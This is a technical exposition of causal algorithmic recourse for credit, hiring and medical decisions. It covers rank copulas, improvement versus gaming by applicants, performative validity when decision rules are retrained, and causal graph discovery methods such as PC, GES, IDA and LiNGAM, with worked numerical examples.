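The parameter θ can be expressed as Kendall's τ, the probability that two people keep their order minus the probability that they swap places. If τ is 1, everybody keeps their rank, as in the theorem about increasing equations. If τ is 0, the old rank is irrelevant, and the result is the same as in the subpopulation method, which draws a new value from the people who have the new parent values. If τ is negative, high and low ranks tend to change places.

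To predict the result of an action, the analyst goes through the descendants of the changed variables in causal order. For each descendant, they compute the applicant's old rank, draw a new rank from the copula, and look up the value that has this rank among people whose parent variables have the new values. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the chance of acceptance. The procedure requires post-recourse stability, meaning that the noise behaves the same way at both applications.

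The loan applicant's balance is at the 84th percentile for their salary. The table shows their chance of acceptance after two different raises.

| Kendall's τ | Salary of $85,000 | Salary of $95,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A salary of $85,000 leaves no margin, as before, but an extra $10,000 makes the exact value of τ much less important.

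Plečko and colleagues state that for τ between 0 and 1, the expected new rank equals the old one. This can't be right, because a person with the lowest possible rank can only move up. On average, ranks move towards the middle, so someone who was lucky the first time should expect to do a little worse. The error does not affect the procedure, which draws from the copula itself.

Ordinary records contain no information about τ, so without recourse data the analyst can only try several values. Plečko and colleagues did this with the HELOC data, which describe 10,459 people who applied for a credit line secured on their home. They considered people who were using over half of their credit limit and for whom fewer than 70% of credit accounts had never had a late payment. The action was to raise the share of accounts with no late payments to 85% and cut credit use to 20% of the limit. As τ fell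 from 1 to 0.7, the predicted outcomes for a typical person became more spread out.

It is hard to say what action would raise an applicant's share of accounts without late payments from 70% to 85%. An applicant who has 20 accounts and was never late on 14 of them would have to open another 20 and pay all of them on time, or wait for the late ones to drop off their file. But in the assumed graph, the number of accounts is a cause of the share, so a do-intervention on the share leaves the number of accounts at 20.

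The analyst can estimate τ from recourse data. They learn the ranks from a large set of ordinary records, compute the old and new ranks of the people who acted, and choose the τ that makes the new ranks most probable given the old ones. The analyst must condition on the old ranks because only rejected people act, and they rank lower than average on features that help an application.

A goodness-of-fit test then checks whether Frank's copula describes the pairs of ranks. It measures the distance between the observed pairs and the fitted copula and compares it with the same distance in many data sets simulated from that copula. The analyst recomputes the ranks and τ in each simulation so that errors in estimating them don't cause false rejections.

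Plečko and colleagues had no real recourse data, so they simulated applicants from equations fitted to the HELOC records. In one version, the ranks followed Frank's copula with τ = 2/3. In the other, each new rank was drawn at random from between the old rank and the top, so everybody improved. They repeated the test 100 times, with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs each time. When the ranks followed the copula, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. When everybody improved, most p-values were close to 0, so the test detected that the copula was wrong.

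We cannot tell from a rejection alone what caused it. The ranks may follow a different copula, the noise may have changed between applications, or the graph may omit an unmeasured factor.

When the copula fails, Plečko and colleagues offer an algorithm that assumes no particular link between the ranks. It predicts the distribution of each new value directly from the old value, the old parents and the new parents. The algorithm needs many more before-and-after pairs because it can no longer learn from ordinary records how values are distributed after the action.

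They prove that, for linear equations with normal noise, using the old value makes predictions more accurate if there are enough data. If the noise has variance σ² and the noise terms at the two applications have correlation ρ, the variance of the prediction error falls from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ². For the exam with redrawn stress and sleep, it falls from 6 to 10/3, as in the earlier calculation.

One experiment compared three approaches on the simulated applicants who all improved, using 10,000 ordinary records and a second record for everyone rejected. For 50 new people, the algorithm's predictions were closest to the true distribution. Predictions from the new parents alone came second and those from Frank's copula came last, so an incorrect assumption about ranks was more harmful here than ignoring the old values.

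Real recourse data would be harder to use, because not everyone who gets advice follows it. The methods can correct for this if the chance of acting depends only on recorded features and is never close to 0 or 1. But if the most determined applicants take the course, and their determination, which is not recorded, also raises their scores, the records would show large improvements. A bank that relied on those records would promise too much to everyone else.

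## Does an action change the applicant's qualification or only the decision?

Every method so far counts advice as successful if the decision rule accepts the applicant afterwards. A lender also wants to know whether the applicant will repay, and the loan model has no variable for that. Some actions make an applicant more likely to repay, while others only make the applicant look safer to the lender. To tell them apart, we add the target Y, the quality the lender wants to predict, to the graph.

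In the hiring example, the target is a candidate's qualification as a software engineer. The company cannot observe this before the interview, so it predicts qualification from the master's degree and GitHub activity, which both correlate with it in past records. But a candidate can install a tool that publishes small automatic changes to GitHub every day. This raises their GitHub activity and the company's prediction without changing their qualification.

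### Causes, effects and spouses

König and colleagues sort features by their position relative to Y:

- Causes are the ancestors of Y, such as the degree.
- Direct effects are the children of Y, such as GitHub activity.
- Spouses are the other parents of the direct effects. If some employers forbid their programmers to publish code, working for one of them is a spouse of qualification, because both affect GitHub activity.

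An accurate prediction of Y can require its direct causes, direct effects and spouses, which together form its *Markov blanket*. For example, working for a secretive employer doesn't make anyone a better or worse programmer, but the hiring company needs to know about it to interpret an empty GitHub page. Once a rule uses all the features in the Markov blanket, no other feature in the graph can improve its predictions.

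An action changes only the feature it sets and that feature's descendants in the causal graph, so it can change the applicant's qualification, Y, only if the feature is a cause of Y. An action that changes Y is *improvement*, and one that changes only the prediction is *gaming*.

Applicants can also game features that are neither causes nor effects of the target. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes an insurer that cannot measure how defensively people drive. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, so the insurer's model rates minivan owners as low risk. A reckless driver who buys a minivan gets a better rating but has as many accidents as before.

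Applicants can improve their qualification only by acting on one of its causes, but doing so doesn't guarantee improvement. For example, a degree may teach an applicant nothing new, or not enough to qualify.

### Three kinds of advice

Let Y be 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and let h(x) be the probability that a person with profile x is qualified. The company accepts anyone for whom h(x) is at least t. We write X′ and Y′ for the applicant's features and target after the action a, and γ for the required probability of success. The three kinds of advice are:

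- Nearest counterfactual explanation: minimise cost(x, x′), subject to h(x′) ≥ t
- Causal recourse: minimise cost(x, a), subject to P(h(X′) ≥ t | x, do(a)) ≥ γ
- Improvement-focused causal recourse: minimise cost(x, a), subject to P(Y′ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

Causal recourse adds a probability to Karimi and colleagues' search for the least costly action. The third formula, from *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023), does not contain the decision rule.

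The answers can differ widely, as in a small hiring model that König and colleagues published in 2025. In the model, half of all applicants have a degree. U is an applicant's unmeasured autonomy, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

- Qualification: Y = 1 if U > 0.55 for people without a degree, and if U > 0.45 for people with one
- GitHub activity: the same as Y for people without a degree, and always 1 for people with one

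GitHub activity perfectly predicts qualification among people without a degree, but it is uninformative among people with one, 55% of whom are qualified. With t = 0.5, the company accepts everyone who has a degree or GitHub activity.

A rejected applicant who asks for the nearest accepted profile is told to become active on GitHub. Causal recourse recommends the same action, or a degree if that takes less effort. Either action guarantees acceptance, because in this model a degree automatically leads to GitHub activity. But publishing code alone does not make an applicant qualified, because it does not change Y.

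The degree is the only action that improvement-focused recourse can recommend here, and whether it does depends on how much the analyst knows. An analyst with the full equations can infer that this applicant's U is at most 0.55, since otherwise they would have been active on GitHub. To qualify after getting the degree, the applicant needs a U above 0.45, which has a probability of 0.10/0.55, or 18%. This is below γ = 0.5, so the method recommends nothing. An analyst who knows only the graph uses the subpopulation method. The degree affects every other feature in this model, so the comparison group is everybody, the probability is 55%, and the method recommends the degree.

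The company usually doesn't know whether a rejected applicant is already qualified. König and colleagues therefore do the calculation twice, once for Y = 1 and once for Y = 0, and weight the results by h(x) and 1 − h(x), respectively.

### From improvement to acceptance

An applicant who has become qualified still wants the job. König and colleagues could have required recommended actions to lead to both improvement and acceptance, but they argue that this would withhold useful advice just because the company's rule rejects some applicants who have improved. They prefer to make sure that the rule accepts those applicants.

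For the subpopulation version, they prove that the existing rule is good enough. If the noise terms are independent and h is the true conditional probability, the average score in the subgroup after an action on causes equals the probability γ of being qualified. This gives a lower bound on the share η of people whom the rule accepts. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which rearranges to:

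η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With t = 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, but a 75% chance of improvement guarantees only a 50% chance.

This argument doesn't apply to the individual version, because the analyst uses the applicant's old profile and the company's rule uses only the new one. König and colleagues suggest that the company keep the old application and predict from both profiles and the action. The average of that prediction again equals the probability of improvement.

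The experiments compared the three kinds of advice in four simulated settings, with 200 rejected people in each of ten runs. In one setting, a model predicted programming skill from causes such as a degree and from GitHub data. Another imitated a hospital's Covid screening, in which a visitor could game the prediction by treating a symptom, for example with cough drops, or reduce their actual risk of infection by getting vaccinated. All methods had the correct causal knowledge.

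In the three settings where gaming was possible and took little effort, nearest explanations and causal recourse produced improvement rates close to zero. In the programming setting, they recommended only changes to the GitHub profile. Improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or work experience, and it reliably led to improvement. In the fourth setting, every feature was a cause of the applicant's qualification, so gaming was impossible. Causal recourse led to improvement about half the time there, because its target was a score of 0.5 and the score was accurate.

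The original rule accepted people at the desired rate under all three kinds of advice. König and colleagues then trained other models on the same data that were about equally accurate. These models rarely accepted people who had followed a nearest explanation or causal recourse, but they accepted people who had followed improvement-focused advice nearly as often as the original rule did. Two equally accurate models can rely on different indicators of skill, so a candidate who has raised one indicator may gain nothing under the other model.

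Improvement-focused advice had an average cost of about 4.3, compared with 1.8 for nearest explanations and 1.3 for the individual version of causal recourse. It unsurprisingly produced the most improvement, since König and colleagues evaluated it with the same equations that generated it. More usefully, they found that methods aiming for acceptance can produce almost no improvement. How often that happens outside a simulation depends on how easily applicants can game the decision system.

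### When applicants' actions change the decision rule

When companies retrain their models, the new data will include people who followed earlier advice. If enough candidates install the GitHub tool, GitHub activity stops predicting skill, and the retrained model gives it no weight. The next candidate who follows the old advice gains nothing. Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts, and König and colleagues applied the idea to recourse in 2025.

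In their model, the company retrains on a mixture, in which P(x, y) is the original distribution and P′ is the distribution after people have acted:

α × P(x, y) + (1 − α) × P′(x, y | rejected the first time)

Advice is *performatively valid* if the best retrained rule still accepts every profile that the old rule accepted, whatever the value of α.

To find out when this holds, they draw the graph twice, once for the first application and once for the second, and connect the two with a variable A for the action. A is "do nothing" for accepted applicants and the recommended action for everyone else, so it depends on the old features. The new features depend on A because their equations switch to the recommended values. The noise terms also link the two halves, since an applicant's autonomy is usually the same at both applications.

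The advice stays valid if A is independent of Y′ given the new features, meaning that once we know somebody's new profile, knowing what they did would not help to predict Y′. The retrained score for a profile is an average over people who acted to reach it and people who already had it. Those who already had it have the same equations and noise as before, so a share h(x) of them is qualified. If having acted carries no extra information, the same share of those who acted is qualified, and the retrained score is also h(x).

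König and colleagues prove that without unmeasured common causes, the condition can fail only if the action depends on an effect of the target or changes one.

### Advice that depends on an effect

The degree in the hiring model is an example of the first kind of failure. It is a cause of qualification, so recommending it looks safe. But the company rejects people, and therefore recommends the degree to them, because they have no GitHub activity, and that is evidence of low autonomy:

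action ← old GitHub activity ← old qualification ← autonomy → new qualification

No variable on this path is in the new profile, so the path stays open. Before anyone acts, 55% of people with a degree and GitHub activity are qualified. Those who get a degree on the company's advice end up with the same profile, but only 18% of them are qualified.

Suppose these people make up 20% of the data on which the company retrains. Half of the original applicants have the profile, and all of those who followed the advice do. The share of people with the profile who are qualified is now:

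(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.43

This is below 0.5, so the company rejects everybody with a degree and GitHub activity, including people who had their degrees all along and never received any advice. The score falls below 0.5 once about 7% of the data come from people who followed the advice. The paper gives 0.48 for the 20% mixture because its calculation ignores that only half of the original applicants have a degree, but the conclusion is the same.

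The advice raised the share of these people who are qualified from zero to 18%. But their arrival changes what the profile indicates about qualification. If the company had kept the earlier applications, it could have told the two groups apart and kept accepting those with old degrees. It would still have rejected the people who followed its advice.

The example also shows a gap in the guarantee for the subpopulation version, because the 55% is correct if everybody gets a degree, but only rejected people receive the advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup had warned in 2021 that recourse "may be applied selectively" and that this could create new dependences.

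### Advice to change an effect

The second example from König and colleagues is a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who applies to spend a day outside. The staff know the patient's general score X_C and give them a short examination with the result X_E. The target Y is how safe the patient is that day, and going out is safe if Y is at least 0. (The paper calls Y a risk, but high values count as favourable.)

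- Safety: Y := X_C + U_Y
- Examination: X_E := Y + U_E

The general score and both noise terms are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability that the patient is safe is then Φ((x_C + x_E)/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a threshold of 50%, the staff accept anyone whose two scores add up to at least 0.

A patient with a general score of −1 and an examination result of 0 has a 24% probability of being safe, and the staff refuse. The easiest advice to follow may well be to answer the questions differently and score 1, which raises the predicted probability to exactly 50%.

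The new answers do not make the patient safer. If the noise terms stay the same, the true probability remains 24%. If they change from day to day, with the weather and the choice of questions, the old examination is out of date, only the general score matters, and the probability is Φ(−1), or 16%. A retrained rule averages the patient's probability with the 50% for patients who scored 1 honestly. The average is always below 50%, so the patient is refused again, however few others have taken the same advice.

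If the noise is redrawn, this happens to every patient with a general score below 0 who takes the advice. Patients with a score above 0 are more likely than not to be safe whatever they answer, so the retrained rule accepts them. As more people rehearse their answers, the rule relies less on the examination.

If the noise terms are held fixed, an action that changes only the effects of qualification does not make rejected applicants any more likely to be qualified. Their probability of being qualified was below the threshold, which is why the rule rejected them, and it stays there. If the action gets them accepted, they lower the average probability of being qualified among accepted applicants.

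### When advice about causes stays valid

Acting only on causes avoids the problem with the examination but not the one with the degree. König and colleagues give two assumptions, either of which makes advice about causes valid.

One assumption is that the noise terms of the target and its effects are redrawn for the second application. Old GitHub activity then contains no information about the new noise, which breaks the path from the action to the new qualification. This may be realistic for a patient's mood, but hardly for autonomy.

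The other assumption is that the noise terms stay the same and that the old and new profiles reveal the same information about them. More precisely, the noise terms of Y and its effects must combine into one quantity that an analyst can calculate exactly from the causes, effects and spouses. In the psychiatric model, that quantity is U_Y + U_E, which always equals X_E − X_C. For the patient with X_C = −1 and X_E = 0, it is 1.

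Suppose that therapy raises this patient's general score to −0.5 and the noise stays the same. The examination result then rises to 0.5, and the two scores add up to 0, which is just enough. The difference between them is still 1, and since U_Y and U_E have the same distribution, each is expected to be 0.5. The expected value of Y is therefore −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and the true probability is 50%, as the rule predicts. Knowing about the therapy or the earlier refusal would not improve the prediction, because the old scores contain no information about the noise that the new ones lack.

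Linear models with additive noise satisfy this assumption, as do models with multiplicative noise. The hiring model doesn't, because GitHub activity is informative about autonomy only before the applicant gets the degree.

Neither assumption covers cases where only part of the noise changes, which may be the most common in practice. In the exam example of Plečko and colleagues, ability persists while sleep varies.

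### Experiments with a retrained rule

König and colleagues then measured how much damage retraining does. They used five artificial models with different types of equations and one model of college admissions fitted to real data, where the target was the student's first-year grade average. Each model had one cause and one effect of the target. They assigned a lower cost to acting on the effect, so nearest explanations and causal recourse always recommended acting on the effect, while improvement-focused recourse always recommended acting on the cause.

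They simulated rejected people (5,000 in each artificial model and 1,000 in the college model) following the advice, with their noise terms unchanged. They then refitted the rule to data in which a third of the records came from people who had acted. The table shows how many percentage points lower the acceptance rate of those people was under the refitted rule than under the original.

| Model | Nearest explanation | Causal recourse, individual | Causal recourse, subpopulation | Improvement-focused, both versions |
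|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise added | 94 | 93 | 90 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Curved, noise added | 88 | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| Curved, noise multiplied | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear with noise, then cubed | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| College grades | 81 | 81 | 79 | 0 |

The theory assumes fixed noise, which is true only of the two linear models at the top and the college model, so improvement-focused advice did better than the theory promises. It changed the share of qualified people at a given profile only in the cubed model, where the individual version raised that share by 21 points on average and by up to 67. Having followed the advice was a good sign in that model but a bad one in the hiring model.

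Advice to change the effects of qualification doesn't always push applicants below the threshold. In the nonlinear model with multiplicative noise, it lowered the share of qualified people at a given profile by 12 to 16 percentage points on average, but most of those people stayed above the threshold.

The action costs guaranteed that two of the methods would recommend gaming, so the experiment shows how poorly gaming works after retraining, but not how often these methods would otherwise recommend it. The zeros for improvement-focused recourse are encouraging, but they come from six models with two features each, and the hiring model shows that other results are possible. The college model is odd because a college deciding whom to admit cannot yet have data on an effect of first-year grades. The model makes sense only if the target stands for the ability behind those grades.

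### Retraining again and again

After the company retrains the model once, it will give new advice, people will respond to it, and the model will need retraining again. In July 2026, Avasarala and colleagues studied whether this cycle ever stabilizes.

In their model, a lender scores people with a weighted sum of their features, w·x. Everybody takes the action that gives the best balance of a higher score against a cost that grows with the square of the effort. The action is an additive intervention. A parameter κ measures how cheap it is to act. The best action is:

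a = (κ/2) × C⁻¹ × G × w

C is the cost matrix, and G contains the total effect of each feature on every other, summed over all paths in the graph. The lender then fits new weights to the changed features and targets, and the cycle repeats. The weights are *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same weights.

An example shows why stability can fail. Suppose the lender uses one feature, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the target, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. The lender starts with a weight of w = 0.8. Applicants respond by raising the feature by 3w, which does not change the target. The best new weight is 0.8/(1 + (3w)²).

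Applicants first respond by raising the feature by 2.4 each, and its weight falls to 0.12. At that weight gaming is hardly worthwhile, so the feature becomes informative again and its weight rises to 0.71. In the long run the weight alternates between about 0.62 and 0.18, so advice given in one round is out of date in the next. If applicants raise the feature by only w, the weight settles at 0.59.

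Avasarala and colleagues prove that retraining converges if κ is small enough, and that a lender who takes small steps towards the new weights will also reach a stable point. They tested this on the seven-feature loan model of Karimi and colleagues and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. With full retraining, the Taiwanese model settled within a few rounds for every κ they tried, but the loan model did not settle for κ of 5, 10 or 15. Their theorem guarantees convergence only for κ below about 0.00000001, so it is of little use in either case. After people had responded, the stable weights predicted better than weights that ignored the response, and the advantage grew with κ.

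Avasarala and colleagues state in their abstract that accounting for causal effects reduces gaming, but their experiments don't measure gaming. In both data sets they computed the target from the features, using a formula for the loans and a logistic regression for the credit cards, so neither data set contains an effect of the target, such as GitHub activity. As printed, the formula for the loan score begins with a minus sign, so a higher income lowers the score. They compared their weights with ones that ignore people's responses, but not with improvement-focused advice.

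The model is also limited because its formula for the best action does not contain x, so everybody makes the same change, including people with excellent scores. The score also has no constant term. If the lender fitted one, it would absorb this shared change and the weights would stay the same. In the one-feature example, w would remain 0.8. The instability in these models therefore comes from leaving out a constant term, which most lenders would include. In the 2025 model, only rejected people act, so a constant term can't absorb the change.

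### The price of ignoring effects

A company could avoid this problem by using only causes in its decision rule. It would then have no reason to recommend changing an effect, and its advice couldn't depend on one. In the hiring model, the company would accept everyone with a degree and reject everyone else. Rejected people who then got a degree would have the full range of autonomy, 55% of them would be qualified, and retraining would change nothing.

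But the company would make many more mistakes. With both features, its rule is correct for everyone without a degree and for 55% of those with one, which is 77.5% overall. With the degree alone, it is correct for 55% of applicants, little better than tossing a coin. In the psychiatric example, dropping the examination lowers the share of correct decisions from 83% to 75%, and some of the additional mistakes would involve patients who harm themselves outside the hospital.

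Researchers in *strategic classification*, which studies how people adapt to decision rules, have proposed a compromise that puts less weight on features that are easy to game. König and colleagues point out a drawback, citing a result by Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod that accurate prediction conflicts with rewarding improvement unless the company can measure all causes. König and colleagues therefore recommend keeping effects of qualification in the rule and restricting the advice given to applicants.

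This works only as long as applicants rely on the advice. Candidates can guess that GitHub activity counts, or hear it from friends. König and colleagues also want people to be able to contest a decision, so they would explain how the rule really works to anyone who asks. Someone who suspects that a screening model penalises their country of origin needs that explanation, since advice to get vaccinated would hide the problem. But a job candidate could learn from the same explanation that a few weeks of automated GitHub activity is enough to satisfy the rule.

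The restriction also requires applicants to put in extra effort to keep the company's predictions accurate. In the 2023 experiments, improvement took two to three times as much effort as gaming, and the original rule accepted people either way. An applicant who can reapply before the next retraining is better off gaming. König and colleagues concede that gaming may be justified if the predictor serves a morally questionable purpose. If places are limited, as in the university example, applicants who improve may still be rejected.

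Restricting the advice to causes requires knowing which features are causes, and the next section covers how to learn that. This isn't obvious even in the hiring example. A candidate who spends a year writing real software on GitHub becomes a better programmer, while one who runs the automatic tool doesn't, yet the company's data shows the same GitHub activity for both. If the graph contains only an arrow from qualification to GitHub activity, improvement-focused recourse will never recommend the year of real work, although it may be cheaper than a degree and teach the candidate more.

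## What can establish which causal graph is right?

Advice can improve an applicant's target outcome only by changing its causes, so giving it requires knowing which way the arrows in the causal graph point. Ordinary records help, but they usually fit several graphs. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a mortgage applicant's savings and debt. People with more savings have less debt, perhaps because people use savings to pay off debt or because debt payments leave them less to save.

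Suppose savings S and debt D follow a normal distribution with a correlation of −0.6, and the analyst has rescaled both to mean 0 and variance 1. Two models fit:

- Savings affect debt: S := U_S and D := −0.6·S + U_D, where U_S has variance 1 and U_D has variance 0.64.
- Debt affects savings: D := U_D and S := −0.6·D + U_S, where U_D has variance 1 and U_S has variance 0.64.

Both models give the same means, variances and correlation, which completely determine a normal distribution, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them. But they predict different effects when someone intervenes. Raising a customer's savings by 1 lowers their debt by 0.6 if savings affect debt, and leaves it unchanged if debt affects savings.

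### Markov equivalence

With three variables, records can sometimes settle a direction. Take the degree, qualification and GitHub activity from the hiring example, and suppose the company has tested how qualified its past applicants were. If the degree and activity are each linked to qualification but not to each other, there are four possible graphs:

| Graph | Degree and activity among all applicants | Degree and activity among equally qualified applicants |
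|---|---|---|
| degree → qualification → activity | related | independent |
| degree ← qualification ← activity | related | independent |
| degree ← qualification → activity | related | independent |
| degree → qualification ← activity | independent | related |

In the last graph, qualification is a collider. If practice on GitHub and a degree both teach people to program, then a qualified applicant without a degree probably got their skills from practice. So the company could use its test results to distinguish this graph from the other three, but not to distinguish those three from one another.

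Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are *Markov equivalent*. This happens exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no link between them. (If the causes are linked, the collider leaves no independence behind for anyone to find.) Researchers summarise a class of equivalent graphs with a *completed partially directed acyclic graph*, or CPDAG. It has an arrow where all the graphs in the class agree on the direction and a plain line where they disagree. For the first three graphs in the table, the CPDAG is:

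degree — qualification — activity

One outside fact can determine the remaining directions. If the company knows that the degree affects qualification, the other line must point from qualification to activity, because the opposite direction would make qualification a collider.

The same reasoning applies to the German credit data, where the advice to the 32-year-old depended on the arrow from loan amount to repayment period. In Karimi and colleagues' graph, gender and age form a collider at the amount, so no other graph is in its equivalence class, and the records could in principle determine the arrow's direction. If the period affected the amount instead, age would be unrelated to the period. But the correlation between age and period may be too small to detect. If age and amount had a correlation of 0.1, and amount and period one of 0.6, age and period would have a correlation of only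 0.06. With 1,000 loans, a test at the usual 5% level detects correlations above about 0.062.

### What the analyst has to assume

Inferring a causal graph from independences in the data requires causal sufficiency (no hidden common causes) and faithfulness. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel.

Faithfulness can fail for the lender that looks at the gap between income and spending. If people spend every extra dollar they earn, income and the gap are independent, although income is a direct cause of the gap. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would remove the link between income and the gap. Spending would then look like a collider, and the analyst would conclude that the gap causes spending.

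Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that nobody can test faithfulness. They add that the usual defence, that effects cancel exactly only by an extraordinary coincidence, doesn't cover near-cancellations. An analyst with a finite number of records can't distinguish these from exact cancellations. Near-cancellations are surprisingly common in linear models with normal noise, and they become more common as the number of variables and arrows grows.

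### From a class of graphs to a set of effects

An analyst who knows only the Markov equivalence class can still compute the effect that each of its graphs implies. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) introduces a method for this, IDA, for linear models with normal noise. For each graph in the class, IDA estimates the effect by regressing the outcome on the variable of interest and that variable's parents. If the outcome is one of the parents, the effect is zero. IDA returns the collection of effects.

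Suppose a lender's records give this CPDAG:

education — income — savings — debt

There are eight ways to direct three lines, but half of them create a collider. The remaining four graphs each have one starting variable, from which all the arrows point away. If savings and debt have a correlation of −0.6 as before, the possible effects of savings on debt are:

| Starting variable | Parent of savings | Effect of savings on debt |
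|---|---|---|
| Education | income | −0.6 |
| Income | income | −0.6 |
| Savings | none | −0.6 |
| Debt | debt | 0 |

The analyst can conclude that extra savings do not increase debt, and that they reduce it by at most 0.6. If the set did not include zero, the analyst could also conclude that savings affect debt by at least the smallest absolute value in the set.

Three graphs out of four amounts to a 75% probability only if all the graphs are equally plausible. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (Maathuis and Nandy, 2015) makes this assumption when it suggests guessing that an effect is positive if six graphs give an effect of 1 and a seventh gives −1. Knowledge about people is a better guide than counting graphs. If education affects income, every other arrow in the chain has to point away from education, and the effect is −0.6.

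Listing every graph is slow when there are many variables, so Maathuis and colleagues also offer a faster version of their method that lists only the possible sets of parents. In the example it returns −0.6 twice and 0 once, which gives the right range but not the number of graphs behind each effect. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) gives an example in which one set of parents belongs to 6 of 10 graphs, which the faster version doesn't record. The paper also provides algorithms that count the graphs efficiently without listing them. The faster version can also return several different estimates of the same effect, and a refinement in *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) removes these duplicates.

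### How many graphs there are

Gillispie and Perlman (2013) counted the Markov equivalence classes for up to ten variables by computer in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*. Dividing each count by the reported ratio of classes to graphs gives the number of graphs.

| Variables | Graphs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 11 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 |
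| 7 | about 1.1 billion | about 313 million |
| 10 | about 4.2·10^18 | about 1.1·10^18 |

A loan model with seven features has over a billion possible graphs. Finding the right Markov equivalence class would greatly narrow the choice, since a class on ten variables contains only 3.7 graphs on average, and more than a quarter of the classes contain just one. But this average is a poor guide to a particular application. If all ten variables are linked to one another, no colliders are informative and the class contains 3,628,800 graphs. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) proves that, for random graphs, classes also become large when links are rare.

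### Searching for the class

Nobody can check 10^18 graphs one by one. The PC algorithm narrows them down with tests of independence:

- Draw a line between every pair of variables.
- Remove the line between any two variables that are independent.
- For pairs that still have a line, test again among people with the same value of one neighbouring variable, then of two, and so on. Remove the line if the pair becomes independent.
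- If two unlinked variables share a neighbour, and the algorithm did not need to hold that neighbour fixed to make them independent, the neighbour is a collider. Point both lines at it.
- Direct any other line whose opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

The algorithm can restrict itself to neighbours because two unlinked variables always become independent once the parents of one of them are held fixed.

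With a finite number of records, any test can give a wrong result, and an early mistake changes which tests come later. Maathuis and Nandy describe an extreme case, with 5,361 genes measured in only 63 yeast samples. The order of the columns in the data file should not matter, but when researchers shuffled it 25 times, PC found about 5,000 links each time and only about 2,000 links appeared in almost every run. A modified version called PC-stable removes this dependence on column order. A lender has far more records than variables, but it should still shuffle the columns and see what changes.

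Greedy equivalence search (GES) scores each class by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity. Starting from a graph without links, it adds whichever link improves the score most until no addition improves it, and then deletes links in the same way. With the common BIC score, normally distributed data and 1,000 records, GES links two otherwise unconnected variables only if their correlation is above about 0.083. All graphs in a class get the same score, so GES also cannot determine the direction of the link between savings and debt. Both algorithms find the right class if they have unlimited data and their assumptions hold.

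### Directing arrows with assumptions about noise

The savings and debt models are indistinguishable because their relationships are linear and their variables are normally distributed. If the noise is not normal, the direction of causation in a linear model can be identifiable from the data. Suppose savings, measured from their average, are 1 or −1 with equal probability, and debt is U minus savings, where U is also 1 or −1.

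- Predicting debt from savings leaves an error of 1 or −1, whatever the savings are.
- Predicting savings from debt has a best slope of −0.5. If debt is 0, the error is 1 or −1. If debt is 2 or −2, the error is always 0.

The errors are independent of the predictor only in the true direction, and a method called LiNGAM uses this to direct every arrow. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) summarises two other conditions that identify the graph. Either the equations are strictly nonlinear with additive noise of any shape, or they are linear with normal noise and all noise terms have the same variance.

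Amounts of money are rarely normally distributed, so the idea seems promising for loan records, but it depends on the noise being additive. If each person saves a fixed share of their salary and that share varies between people, the errors are larger for high earners even in the true causal direction. Kugler and colleagues show in simulations that LiNGAM also struggles when the noise is only slightly non-normal. This applies to the salaries in the loan model, which follow a Poisson distribution with mean 10 and are therefore close to normal.

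### How reliable is discovery?

Researchers test these methods mostly on simulated data, for which they know the true graph. Reisach and colleagues found that variance tends to increase along the causal order in these simulations, a pattern that real data may lack. For example, in a three-variable chain where each variable is 1.5 times the one before plus noise with variance 1, the variances are 1, 3.25 and 8.3, so sorting by variance recovers the causal order. In their typical linear simulations, variance increased along more than 94% of causal paths on average. A deliberately simple method that sorts variables by variance and then runs regressions matched the best recent methods on these simulations.

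When Reisach and colleagues standardised the variables, the same recent methods found neither the true graph nor its class. A lender can't rely on the variances in its files, because recording savings in cents instead of dollars multiplies their variance by 10,000. Even after standardisation, simulated data keep a subtler pattern, in which causes explain a growing share of each variable's variance along the causal order. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites measurements of both patterns in two real systems with known causes, a river network and a laboratory device, which were at opposite extremes. Yet *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) still finds extremely strong ordering by variance in the usual simulations.

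Kugler and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a neutral benchmark. In one of their tests, an algorithm called FLOP beat a version of LiNGAM on random graphs with 50 variables, even though the noise suited LiNGAM. FLOP tries to find only the Markov equivalence class, then picks one of its graphs at random. The classes in this test were so small that a random pick was nearly always close to the true graph. On chains of 50 variables, where the class contains 50 graphs, LiNGAM won.

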